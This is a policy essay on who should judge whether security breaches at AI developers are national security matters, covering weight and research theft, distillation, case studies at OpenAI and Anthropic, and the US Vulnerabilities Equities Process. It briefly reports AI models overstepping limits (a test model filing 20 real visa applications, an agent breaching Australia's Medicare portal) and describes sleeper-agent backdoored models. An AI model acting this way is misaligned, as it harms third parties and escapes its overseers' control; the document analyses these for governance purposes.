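# Who should judge whether a security incident at an AI developer is a national security matter

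## What it means to call a breach a national security matter

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Like other companies, these AI developers have security incidents. An outsider may get into their systems, an employee may copy research before leaving for a rival, or someone may tamper with a model. In a newer kind of incident, a model under test breaks into somebody else's computer. Most incidents concern only the company and perhaps its customers, but some may also concern the state, for instance if the loss would strengthen a foreign military. The facts of an incident rarely settle this on their own, so somebody has to judge. In the United States, company lawyers, boards of officials, prosecutors, a cabinet department or sometimes the victim of an intrusion may decide, depending on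 the circumstances.

### What a thief can take

The most obvious target is the model itself. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights, which RAND, an American research organisation, describes as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone with a full copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model or retrain it, possibly to remove its developer's safeguards. A state has reason to care once the model can help an adversary, for example by finding flaws in the software that runs a power grid.

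Developers also hold algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that a thief can use stolen weights without further research, whereas a stolen insight helps the thief build later models. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who had stolen this method before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

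The case for treating such know-how as a national asset rests on how much computing it saves. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. A country short of advanced chips could therefore make up part of the gap with better methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks on a reported budget about ten times smaller. But DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, not earlier experiments, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

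Source code contains much of this know-how in working form. A complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines, more than anyone can memorise, and a thief who copies it does not have to rebuild it. But design documents may describe the same methods, and the people who wrote the code may remember them, so a company cannot measure its loss by counting copied files.

An intruder may also be able to use an unreleased model without stealing the model itself. Developers use some models internally long before releasing them, and never release others. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, warns that Chinese hackers could come to know more about the most advanced American models than American security officials do. The intruder loses access when the developer closes the account, but can still use the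 collected answers to train another model. This technique, called distillation, requires no break-in when the model is sold publicly. According to an analysis in Just Security, the US government has an interest in stopping covert distillation apart from the companies' lost sales, which is to keep the copied capabilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems.

An intruder can also commit sabotage, changing something instead of taking it. Researchers have built "sleeper agent" models that look harmless in testing and misbehave later. The Cipher Brief raises the possibility that a foreign state could plant such behaviour in systems meant for American infrastructure or defence.

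Not every theft from an AI developer is a national loss. Some techniques give their owner an advantage for only a few weeks before others find them independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also decline to say that guarding insights is generally better than sharing them. They call the question highly contested, since a method that improves medical reasoning carries different risks from one that makes weapons easier to build.

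### What follows from the label

Five parts of the US government matter most here. The FBI investigates federal crimes and counters foreign spying inside the United States. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign intelligence from electronic signals and works on cybersecurity. Its Super Intelligence Security Center now advises AI companies on incidents, as NSA (2026) announced in October. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps companies and civilian agencies defend their networks. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, prosecutes federal crimes. The Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive goods, software and technology.

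A company that calls in federal agencies can expect help. Under the Obama administration's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (PPD-41, 2016), the Justice Department leads the investigation of a significant cyber incident through the FBI. Its agents collect evidence at the victim's site, look for other victims and try to establish who carried out the incident and for whom. Homeland Security leads the technical assistance, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads the intelligence support. Intelligence officers may also know of an attack in preparation, but they can often share this only in classified briefings, which company staff need security clearances to attend. The Cipher Brief proposes such briefings for AI developers, modelled on an existing programme for critical infrastructure companies.

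The thief can also face consequences. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, a person who steals a trade secret to benefit a foreign government faces a heavier penalty than one who steals it for a competitor. Officials can also act abroad. In April 2026, a White House memorandum quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, and previewed steps to hold them accountable. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA publicly named six China-based AI firms, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported.

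Some of the consequences fall on the developer that was breached. Export rules can require it to get a licence before it sends technology abroad, or even shows it to a foreign employee at home. Secrecy rules could restrict developers much more. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, compares the leading AI companies to private nuclear facilities and would have the state classify the riskiest models and the methods for building them, and vet the staff who work on them. Arnold has written at length about the harms of government secrecy and still thinks the danger justifies it. Advocates of lighter regulation reply that the companies already have strong reasons to protect themselves. A developer that expects its research to be classified also has a reason to keep quiet about a breach, which is a drawback of proposals like Arnold's.

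The government's possible responses to a breach have separate legal requirements, so calling it a national security matter does not trigger them all. The FBI can investigate a theft that has no foreign connection. An espionage charge requires proof about the defendant's purpose, and an export restriction relies on separate powers. When people argue over whether a breach "is" a national security matter, they are often arguing about one of these responses without saying which.

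### Four decisions

Part of the confusion comes from running together four decisions:

- **Notification:** whether to tell a government body, in confidence, that an incident has happened.
- **Determination:** whether the incident meets a national security test, as a formal finding by a named person or body.
- **Disclosure:** whether to tell the public or investors.
- **Response:** what to do about the incident.

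Suppose a developer called Alder finds that someone has used a contractor's password to copy part of its training code and to query an unreleased model for nine days. Alder's chief lawyer decides to notify the FBI. FBI agents trace the password to a broker who works for a foreign intelligence service, and a group of White House officials determines that the theft is likely to harm national security. Nobody at Alder takes part in that determination. Alder's board then decides whether to tell the public. Meanwhile, Alder's engineers respond by closing the account, prosecutors by charging the broker, and diplomats by protesting to the foreign government.

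If the facts were slightly different, the answers could differ from one another. The officials might find that the broker was working alone and decide that the theft was not a national security matter, but Alder would still have been right to notify them. The theft might be grave, and Alder might say nothing in public for months at the FBI's request. Or the intruder might have taken only customers' personal details, which Alder would still have to disclose even though the theft would be of little interest to an intelligence agency.

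Officials do not always keep these decisions separate. In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The department processed none of them, and an official said that nobody had compromised its systems. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but went to the real one when the copy failed to load. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, responded with a statement demanding immediate notification from all AI companies, openness towards the public, and remedies for anyone harmed. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) published the statement in full. It called notification and remediation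 together "a critical national security obligation". The task force thus applied the national security label to the company's duties, without finding that these particular applications had harmed national security or saying what would happen to a company that kept silent. It has since put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents.

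A week after that statement, three agencies published voluntary guidance that handles the point more carefully. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) has separate entries for notifying the government and for sharing information publicly. (NIST is the federal standards institute.)

### What the law defines instead

US law has no single definition that a private company can use to decide when an incident becomes a national security incident. The closest is the PPD-41 test for a "significant cyber incident", one "likely to result in demonstrable harm" to any of several interests, including national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, and public health and safety. An incident can therefore be significant without affecting national security as most people understand it. The test also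 requires a prediction, since the harm need only be likely. SecurityWeek describes the companion scale, from zero to five, that agencies use to grade incidents.

PPD-41 is a president's instruction to federal agencies, not a statute, so it does not require AI developers or any other companies to report anything. It defines a significant incident, but its main text names no official who must decide whether an incident qualifies. Agencies come closest to making that decision when they set up a joint group to handle a particular incident. A White House committee can order such a group, or any two of the participating agencies can request one. DiMolfetta reports in *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* that the Trump administration planned to re-examine the directive, including its choice of lead agencies.

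The statutes each define something other than a national security matter, for their own purposes. The law on federal information security defines an "incident" as, roughly, an event that endangers information or a computer system without lawful authority, or that breaks security rules. By that definition, a stolen laptop and a stolen frontier model are both incidents. Whether a breach violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main anti-hacking statute, depends on whether someone intentionally entered a computer without authorisation. The Economic Espionage Act applies to the theft of trade secrets and takes into account whom the thief meant to benefit. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) covers serious incidents at companies that run critical infrastructure, and directs their reports to CISA.

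State AI laws are closer to the subject, but they focus on physical harm. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) lists the reporting deadlines: California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and from the start of 2027 New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. All three states use essentially the same narrow definition. In California, the theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, the developer would have nothing to report under that part of the definition.

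### Who knows what

Even if Congress wrote a single test, someone would have to apply it, and the company and the government each have part of the knowledge needed. The company knows what the intruder reached. Its engineers can say whether the copied code contains a method that no competitor has, whether the weights file was complete, and how far the unreleased model surpasses anything on sale. The government has a better chance of knowing who was behind the intrusion and what they could do with what they took. A stolen training method is worth little to someone without the computers, data and engineers to use it, though they could sell it to someone who has them. Finding out whether a given foreign laboratory has those resources, and whether it works with its country's army, is a job for an intelligence agency.

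A company or a government agency can misjudge a breach if it decides alone. OpenAI judged the matter alone when an intruder got into its internal messaging system in 2023. An agency working alone might recognise a hostile intelligence service at once but have no idea whether it took something important or routine test results. Each side's own knowledge is also incomplete in practice, because companies lose track of what left their networks, and attribution can take months or fail.

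The company usually learns of an incident first, and officials cannot assess one they have not heard about, so a company's decision not to notify them often prevents any determination of whether it is a national security matter. Waiting for certainty before notifying them has a similar effect. When one of OpenAI's agents (AI models that act on their own) breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, the company took a month to tell the Australian government, and did so by writing to a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI later conceded it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its own investigation first. Officials also have reasons to withhold information, since a warning to a company may expose the source it came from.

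A judgment about whether an incident is a national security matter can fail because the wrong person made it or because the right person lacked half the facts. The test may miss a quiet theft, or the decision may come after the thief has finished copying. If nobody can review the decision, a false alarm may hold up a company's research for months, and a real loss may be ignored. Five questions therefore apply to every case: who judged, on what information, by what test, how fast, and with what review.

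## The 2023 breach at OpenAI, which the company judged by itself

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of the company's newest technology from an online forum where employees discussed it. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April, and they also told the board, but not the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The New York Times reported the breach on 4 July 2024, citing two anonymous sources who knew about it. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran the story, as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

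OpenAI did not dispute the main facts. In a statement printed in Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024), a spokesperson said the company had "identified and fixed the underlying security issue" and had told its board and employees at the time. So the only people known to have reviewed the executives' judgment in the fifteen months between the staff meeting and the Times story worked for OpenAI or sat on its board.

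### The executives' reasons

According to the two sources, the executives kept the news from the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not consider the breach a national security matter, since they believed the hacker was a private person with "no known ties to a foreign government". It presumably also mattered to them that the hacker had not reached the model systems. Fox Business said the breach's "limited scope" was the reason they did not tell law enforcement.

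Whether customer data was stolen is a poor test of whether a breach matters to national security. It is a sensible test for deciding whether to warn customers, who may need to change a password or watch a bank account. Some customer records would interest a foreign intelligence service, such as those of officials, but a hacker could leave all customer records untouched and still steal a valuable training method.

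A better reason is that the hacker did not reach the model systems. Without the weights, the hacker had no model to run, and without the source code, anyone using the stolen details would have had to rebuild the methods from descriptions. Much of what people write in a work forum is also out of date within months. Still, a forum where researchers discuss their latest work is an obvious place to find algorithmic insights, which can fit in a message. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld such details, including the model's size, architecture and training method, citing competition and safety. To judge the loss, someone would have had to go through the messages the hacker read and pick out the unpublished methods. It is not publicly known whether anyone at OpenAI did this.

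OpenAI based its national security judgment on the hacker's identity, which a company is badly placed to establish. Its engineers can see which accounts, addresses and tools an intruder used and which pages the intruder opened, and it can hire a forensic firm to compare those traces with earlier intrusions. Sometimes that is enough, particularly with an amateur who boasts or asks for money. But a foreign intelligence service can buy stolen access from a criminal or pay a contractor to do the work, and then the traces lead only to that intermediary. Finding out who paid may take bank records that the FBI can obtain by legal order, or messages that the NSA has intercepted. OpenAI knew of no ties between the hacker and a foreign government, but it had not asked the agencies most likely to know of any.

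A later case at OpenAI shows how a company and the government can divide the work. In October 2026 OpenAI found a hidden recorder in a conference room used for highly confidential meetings, and the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national (Compton and Casiano, 2026, *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room*). He was charged with using a device to intercept conversations, or trying to (Department of Justice, 2026, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*). Within a week prosecutors added that he had communicated with a Saudi royal, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). These are allegations, and contact with a royal does not prove that he was working for one. But while OpenAI was able to find the recorder by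 itself, the public learned of the alleged foreign contact from federal prosecutors.

If the executives were right that the 2023 hacker was acting alone, the risk was lower, since a lone hacker may never show the material to anyone. But the material would have been worth just as much to a foreign laboratory, and the hacker could have sold it to one or posted it online. An intruder's identity is therefore fairly weak evidence of where stolen research will go next.

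The executives also appear to have based their decision about whether to notify the FBI on their view of the hacker. They did not need to know whether a state was involved before contacting the FBI, because an investigation would have been a way to find out. If the FBI had agreed with them, OpenAI would have had an independent opinion to show its worried employees.

In the executives' defence, few people in 2023 thought a language model could do much damage in the wrong hands. Even in July 2024, the Times story reported little evidence that current AI was a significant national security risk, and cited studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others that found AI was not significantly more dangerous than a search engine. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the paper that the theft of her company's latest technology would "probably not" be hugely harmful to society, though it might speed up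 something for a bad actor later. This defence is fair for the models of the time but weaker for the research, which would be useful to a thief mainly for building later models.

### The memo to the board

Some OpenAI employees took the breach as a sign that China could steal the company's technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024.

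Aschenbrenner gave his version in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had first shown the memo, which called the company's security "egregiously insufficient", to colleagues and a few leaders, most of whom said it was helpful. A few weeks later there was "a major security incident", and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board then pressed management about security, he said, and HR gave him a formal warning. An HR official told him it was racist to worry about Chinese Communist Party espionage. When OpenAI dismissed him months later, it gave leaking as the reason. He had shared a brainstorming document on safety with three outside researchers, after removing what he considered sensitive. By his account, the company told him that without the earlier warning over the memo, it would have given him a warning instead of firing him.

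OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, but that "this did not lead to his separation". She said OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims, including his descriptions of its security and this incident. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cites a report in The Information that the company fired him for allegedly leaking information to journalists, which is a different accusation from the one he describes. People outside OpenAI cannot determine from the public statements why he was fired.

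The dates do not fit together either. The Times placed the memo after the breach of early 2023. But Bourgeois said OpenAI had dealt with that breach and told the board before Aschenbrenner joined. Aschenbrenner told Patel he joined when the superalignment team had just started, in the middle of the year. According to a footnote to Patel's transcript, an item previously linked at the words "major security incident" was not the one Aschenbrenner meant. The Times may have treated two incidents as one. If so, OpenAI had another serious incident after the first, and the public still does not know what it was.

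Whichever incident prompted it, the memo went to the board, the only body that could overrule the executives. If Aschenbrenner's account is right, the board responded, but the warning he received would have discouraged other employees from writing to it. The board also had no intelligence about the hacker beyond what OpenAI had gathered, so its review could not correct a mistake about whether the hacker had foreign ties.

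### Mythos Preview, April 2026

Three years later, an incident at Anthropic involved a model that the company itself considered dangerous. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that, in testing, the model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser and had written working programs to exploit them. Anthropic gave access to 11 named partners and about 40 other organisations so that defenders could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

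A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model the same day. They had been using it for two weeks when Bloomberg published *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). The group gathered on Discord, a chat service, to collect information about unreleased AI models. They used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates models for Anthropic. They guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's naming habits and from data that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that supplies AI training services. The theft from Mercor therefore helped a second group of private individuals reach a restricted model. OpenAI's reasoning in 2023 left out the possibility that stolen information could pass from one group to another in this way.

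The group proved its access to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration. It used the model where it was running, and no report says it copied the weights. Bloomberg's source said members had not used Mythos for hacking and could also access other unreleased Anthropic models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group reportedly avoided offensive tasks to avoid notice, which is less reassuring than a lack of interest in them would be.

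Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment, and had no indication that its own systems were affected or that the activity extended beyond the vendor. It described the incident's seriousness in terms of which computers the outsiders had reached. But Anthropic had restricted the model because of what a user could do with it, and the outsiders could use it. By the reasons OpenAI gave in 2023, the incident would have counted as harmless, because according to the available reports it involved private individuals, no customer data and no stolen weights. In Anthropic's favour, a company that hosts a model can close the account and may be able to check what the users asked for, but it can do neither once someone has copied the weights.

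David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez, for *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026), that if a "random Discord online forum" could get the model, then China had already breached it. He had a point about how easy the entry was, but he inferred the breach from that ease and offered no sign of a Chinese intrusion. Checking his claim would take access to intelligence that neither he nor Anthropic could be expected to have.

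Officials were well placed to understand the model. The NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had access to it, SiliconANGLE reported, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly confirmed that the company had talked to the government about Mythos, according to Cyber Daily. But discussing a model's abilities with officials does not notify them that strangers are using it. In its published statement, Anthropic did not say when it had learned of the access, whether it had told either agency, or what the group had asked the model to do. The vendor's name is not public either.

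### What the law required

Based on the public facts, neither company had a clear legal duty to notify the US government. No general federal law requires a company to tell the FBI that it has been hacked. State data breach laws require companies to notify people whose personal information was stolen, but nothing suggests that either incident involved such information. The federal rule on disclosing cyber incidents to investors covers only companies with publicly traded securities, and neither developer had any at the time. CIRCIA became law in 2022, but companies did not have to report under it until CISA issued a final rule, which it had not done by April 2026.

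California's AI reporting law was in force by the time of the Mythos access, but its definition of an incident was too narrow to cover it. The European Union also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but it is unclear whether this applied to a preview restricted to selected partners. Contracts with customers or agencies could also have required notice, but their terms are not public.

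### What had changed since 2023

By 2026 the government cared far more about these models. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How a shadow AI tool transfixed Washington* (2026) described an administration trying to confront the cybersecurity risks of Mythos in the same week that the unauthorised access became public. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that worry about Chinese access to Mythos helped send officials "into a panic" in June, shortly before they restricted two later Anthropic models. It is unclear whether the Discord group had anything to do with that worry. OpenAI had brought Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, onto its board in 2024, so one of its directors now knew what the agencies could find out.

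An incident at Anthropic in October 2026 suggests that companies had also become more willing to call in the authorities. Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to look for weaknesses under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. In less than 12 hours, the agents found a way in through other companies' business software. Chowdhary (2026) reported in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and staff messages about Anthropic's advanced models. The messages resemble what the hacker read at OpenAI in 2023. This time the company told federal officials, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language account, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

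The two companies still disagreed about what the incident meant. Anthropic said that the agents had not reached its source code, model weights or customers' conversations, and that Cathedral had overstated the national security implications. Cathedral, which sells security tools to the government, called the findings a wake-up call for American companies. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an unnamed Trump administration official who took the more serious view, saying that if "a bunch of kids" could get in, the Chinese might not be far behind. No law made any of the three responsible for deciding whether the breach was a national security matter.

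## The Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where agencies decide together

For one kind of secret, the US government does have a standing group of agencies that decides. When a federal agency discovers a vulnerability, meaning a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use, it can tell the company that makes the product, which will probably repair it. Or it can keep the flaw to itself and use it to spy on foreign targets or collect evidence. A repair protects everyone who uses the product, including those targets. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) is how agencies settle the choice among themselves. ("Equities" is Washington jargon for the interests an agency has at stake.)

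The VEP is a rare published procedure in which several agencies weigh a security secret by written criteria, though it was not built for thefts from AI developers. It dates from 2010. Officials said little about it until 2014, when researchers found Heartbleed, a bug in a widely used encryption library that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about the bug for at least two years and had used it, which the NSA denied (Christopher Soghoian, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, 2026). The White House published the current rules, the VEP charter, in November 2017, with a statement that Sauter (2017) reprinted in *Document*.

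### How a flaw moves through the process

An agency must submit a flaw that is both newly discovered and not publicly known. "Newly discovered" covers anything the government has learned of since 16 February 2010, when the first version of the process took effect. Agencies may submit older flaws. A flaw counts as publicly known once the company that makes the product knows about it, even if nobody has published it. The charter excludes badly configured devices and products that never had any security features.

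Ten departments and agencies sit on the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly, or sooner if something is urgent. They are the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The FBI takes part through Justice, and the NSA and the military's Cyber Command take part through Defense. A White House cybersecurity official directs the process. As its secretariat, the NSA passes on submissions, arranges discussions and keeps the records.

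A contested flaw goes through these steps:

1. The agency that found the flaw notifies the secretariat as soon as practicable. It describes the flaw, names the affected products and recommends either disclosing the flaw or restricting knowledge of it.
2. Within one business day, the secretariat alerts the other agencies and asks whether they have an interest at stake.
3. An agency that claims an interest has five business days to agree or disagree with the recommendation.
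4. If it disagrees, specialists from both agencies have seven business days to look for a consensus with the secretariat's help. If they fail, they draw up options for the board.
5. The board tries to agree. If it cannot, it votes on a preliminary determination.
6. An agency with an interest at stake can contest the result, which takes the dispute up to the National Security Council. If nobody contests it, the determination becomes final.
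7. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that found the flaw tells the vendor, preferably within seven business days, and follows up on the repair.

Steps two to four take at most 13 business days. After that, the charter sets no firm deadline for the board to vote or for an appeal to end. Any flaw the government keeps secret is reconsidered every year.

The board can also choose something between full disclosure and silence. It can advise users on protecting themselves without revealing the flaw, limit how agencies may use it, warn American and allied governments in a classified message, or inform the vendor indirectly.

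### What the board weighs

The charter starts from a default. Agencies should disclose a flaw unless they have a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. An annex then groups the considerations under four headings:

| Considerations | Examples of the questions |
|---|---|
| Defence | How widely do people use the product, and how far do they rely on its security? What access would an attacker need? How likely is somebody else to find the flaw? Would the vendor repair it, and would users install the repair? |
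| Intelligence, law enforcement and operations | Can agencies use the flaw to gather intelligence or evidence? Do they have another way to get the same result? Would disclosure expose a source or a method? |
| Commercial interests | If people learned that the government had known of the flaw, what would that do to its relations with industry? |
| Foreign partners | What would the same revelation do to its relations with other countries? |

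The questions come without scores or weights, so two officials could answer them all in the same way and still vote differently.

Suppose NSA analysts find a flaw in Kestrel, an invented program for controlling pumps and valves remotely. About 300 American water utilities use it, and so does a foreign supplier of missile parts whose engineering files the NSA would like to read. On a Monday, the NSA submits the flaw and recommends restricting it. On Tuesday, acting as secretariat, it circulates its own submission. Homeland Security and Energy have until the following Tuesday to respond, and both object.

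In the talks that follow, Homeland Security's specialists point out that an attacker could reach many Kestrel systems over the internet without a password, and that utilities need an early start because they are slow to install repairs. The NSA's specialists reply that they have no other way into the missile supplier, and that few people have the equipment needed to find the flaw. Commerce worries that Kestrel's maker will lose foreign customers if the story comes out, and State worries about an ally whose utilities use the same program.

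The specialists do not agree, so the dispute goes to the board's next monthly meeting. Most members vote to let the NSA use the flaw against the supplier for 60 days. Meanwhile, Homeland Security advises utilities to take Kestrel off the open internet, without saying why. The Department of Energy could contest the decision but does not. After 60 days, the NSA tells Kestrel's maker about the flaw, and the maker starts working on a fix.

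Much of this decision depends on a guess about how soon somebody else would find the flaw. If others can find it in that time, the 60 days of spying also leave 300 utilities open to attack. AI makes the guess riskier, because a capable model may let many people find flaws that few could find before. Michael Daniel, who oversaw the process at the White House under Obama, argues in *After the Flood* (2026) that the government must change how it keeps flaws for offensive use because AI will find so many. The volume is a problem in itself for a board that meets once a month.

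### The published figures

The latest widely circulated figures are for fiscal year 2023, which ended that September. Agencies disclosed 39 vulnerabilities to vendors or the public that year, according to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Of these, 29 were new submissions, and the other ten came from earlier years and had been reconsidered. Repeated reviews therefore do change some decisions, though an agency may also disclose a flaw because it is no longer useful.

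ODNI could report how many flaws the government had disclosed, but the number that vendors had repaired "is unknown". The statute, which congress.wiki reproduces, requires an unclassified appendix with both the number of flaws disclosed and the number known to have been patched.

The public also cannot work out what share of flaws the government keeps. *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, by Zetter, reports that the number of flaws submitted and the number excluded from review appear only in the classified report to the congressional intelligence committees. The 39 disclosures would be most of the flaws if agencies submitted 45, but only a small share if they submitted 400. The total also counts a flaw in a popular phone the same as one in an obscure printer.

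Earlier numbers have similar gaps. In 2015 the NSA reported that it had disclosed 91 percent of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review, a figure quoted in a critical essay from The Century Foundation. The percentage does not show how long the NSA used those flaws before disclosing them, or how serious the remaining nine percent were. Fortune (2016) reported that Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher, had estimated from interviews, public documents and budgets that the NSA held dozens of flaws. His audience at a hackers' conference had guessed hundreds or thousands. His estimate is some evidence against a vast stockpile, but it is ten years old, and a few dozen flaws in the right products could still endanger many people.

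### Criticisms and replies

The oldest complaint about the process is that it is secret. Before the charter came out, the Century Foundation argued that informal and secret procedures shield officials from meaningful oversight. Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, two former White House cybersecurity officials, proposed public criteria and an executive order binding the whole government, among other reforms listed by Schneier in *Report on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*. The charter included public criteria, but Thompson (2021) judged in *Assessing the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, Three Years After the VEP Charter* that the government had not kept its promises of greater transparency.

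Officials have a good reason not to publish individual decisions, since naming a flaw they have kept would destroy its value and could alert the target. Rob Joyce, who ran the process when the charter appeared, defended keeping some flaws for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked", in a post quoted by the National Cryptologic Foundation (2017). The need to protect individual flaws does not explain why the government also hides the totals, since a foreign target would learn very little from a yearly count of flaws kept.

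Critics also object to how much influence the intelligence agencies have. They are a minority of the board, but the NSA often knows most about the flaw under discussion, may want to use it, and runs the secretariat. Schwartz and Knake wanted to move oversight from the NSA to Homeland Security. In the NSA's favour, it is also responsible for protecting government networks, and its staff can tell a serious flaw from a trivial one. Soghoian still thinks the process is biased towards secrecy.

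The NSA's handling of one Windows flaw supports the critics. The agency had reportedly used the flaw for more than five years when a group called the Shadow Brokers obtained its attack tool, EternalBlue. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. The group published the tool in April, and in May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers in British hospitals and many other places. The US government later blamed North Korea for the attack. The NSA is not solely responsible, because many victims had not installed the patch, but an earlier disclosure would have given them years to do so.

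The exemptions from review may matter more than how the agencies vote. An agency can receive a flaw under a non-disclosure agreement with a company or an understanding with a foreign government, either of which can restrict what it may disclose. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to open an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The FBI said it had not bought the technical details of the method, so it had nothing to submit for review. An agency can therefore avoid the board by buying the use of a flaw without learning how it works. Officials can reply that sellers and allies would share less if every flaw they handed over might go to the vendor. Schwartz and Knake argued that the government should secure the right to disclose whatever it buys.

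### Flaws that companies find

The charter binds federal agencies, not private companies. A company that finds a flaw in somebody else's product can report it, keep it secret or publish it, subject to ordinary law and its contracts. This mattered less when most companies found few flaws. Claude Mythos Preview made it possible to find many more, and Anthropic alone chose which organisations could use the model under Project Glasswing, its restricted release.

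The rules therefore depend on who is using the model. If an NSA analyst uses Mythos to find an unknown flaw, the NSA should submit it to the board, but if an Anthropic engineer finds the same flaw that way, Anthropic decides what to do with it. Once Anthropic tells the vendor, the flaw counts as publicly known under the charter, so agencies that learn of it later do not need to submit it.

In November 2026, Anthropic cut the time it normally allows before disclosing a flaw from 90 days to 30 for the more serious ones and 45 for the rest (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). OpenAI's five-stage plan lets the maintainers of the affected software decide who learns first (Zorz, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, 2026). These rules are simpler than the Vulnerabilities Equities Process charter and probably faster, but they leave out a flaw's intelligence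 value, which a company has little reason to consider and usually cannot judge.

Outsiders have trouble checking how the rules work in practice. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, examined the ledger in which Anthropic records its disclosures. Anthropic had announced 88 published security advisories, a small fraction of the thousands of flaws it had claimed. The one flaw identified by number in the first Glasswing report was missing from the ledger. The larger number may still be right, because a responsible finder doesn't publicize a flaw until the vendor has fixed it. But much as with the VEP, the public gets a count of the flaws disclosed and has no way to check the rest.

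Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, gave the government a role in this work by ordering a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities found by AI, now called Gold Eagle. Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that by August, experts considered the government's promises for the programme overblown but thought it could help organisations decide which vulnerabilities to fix first.

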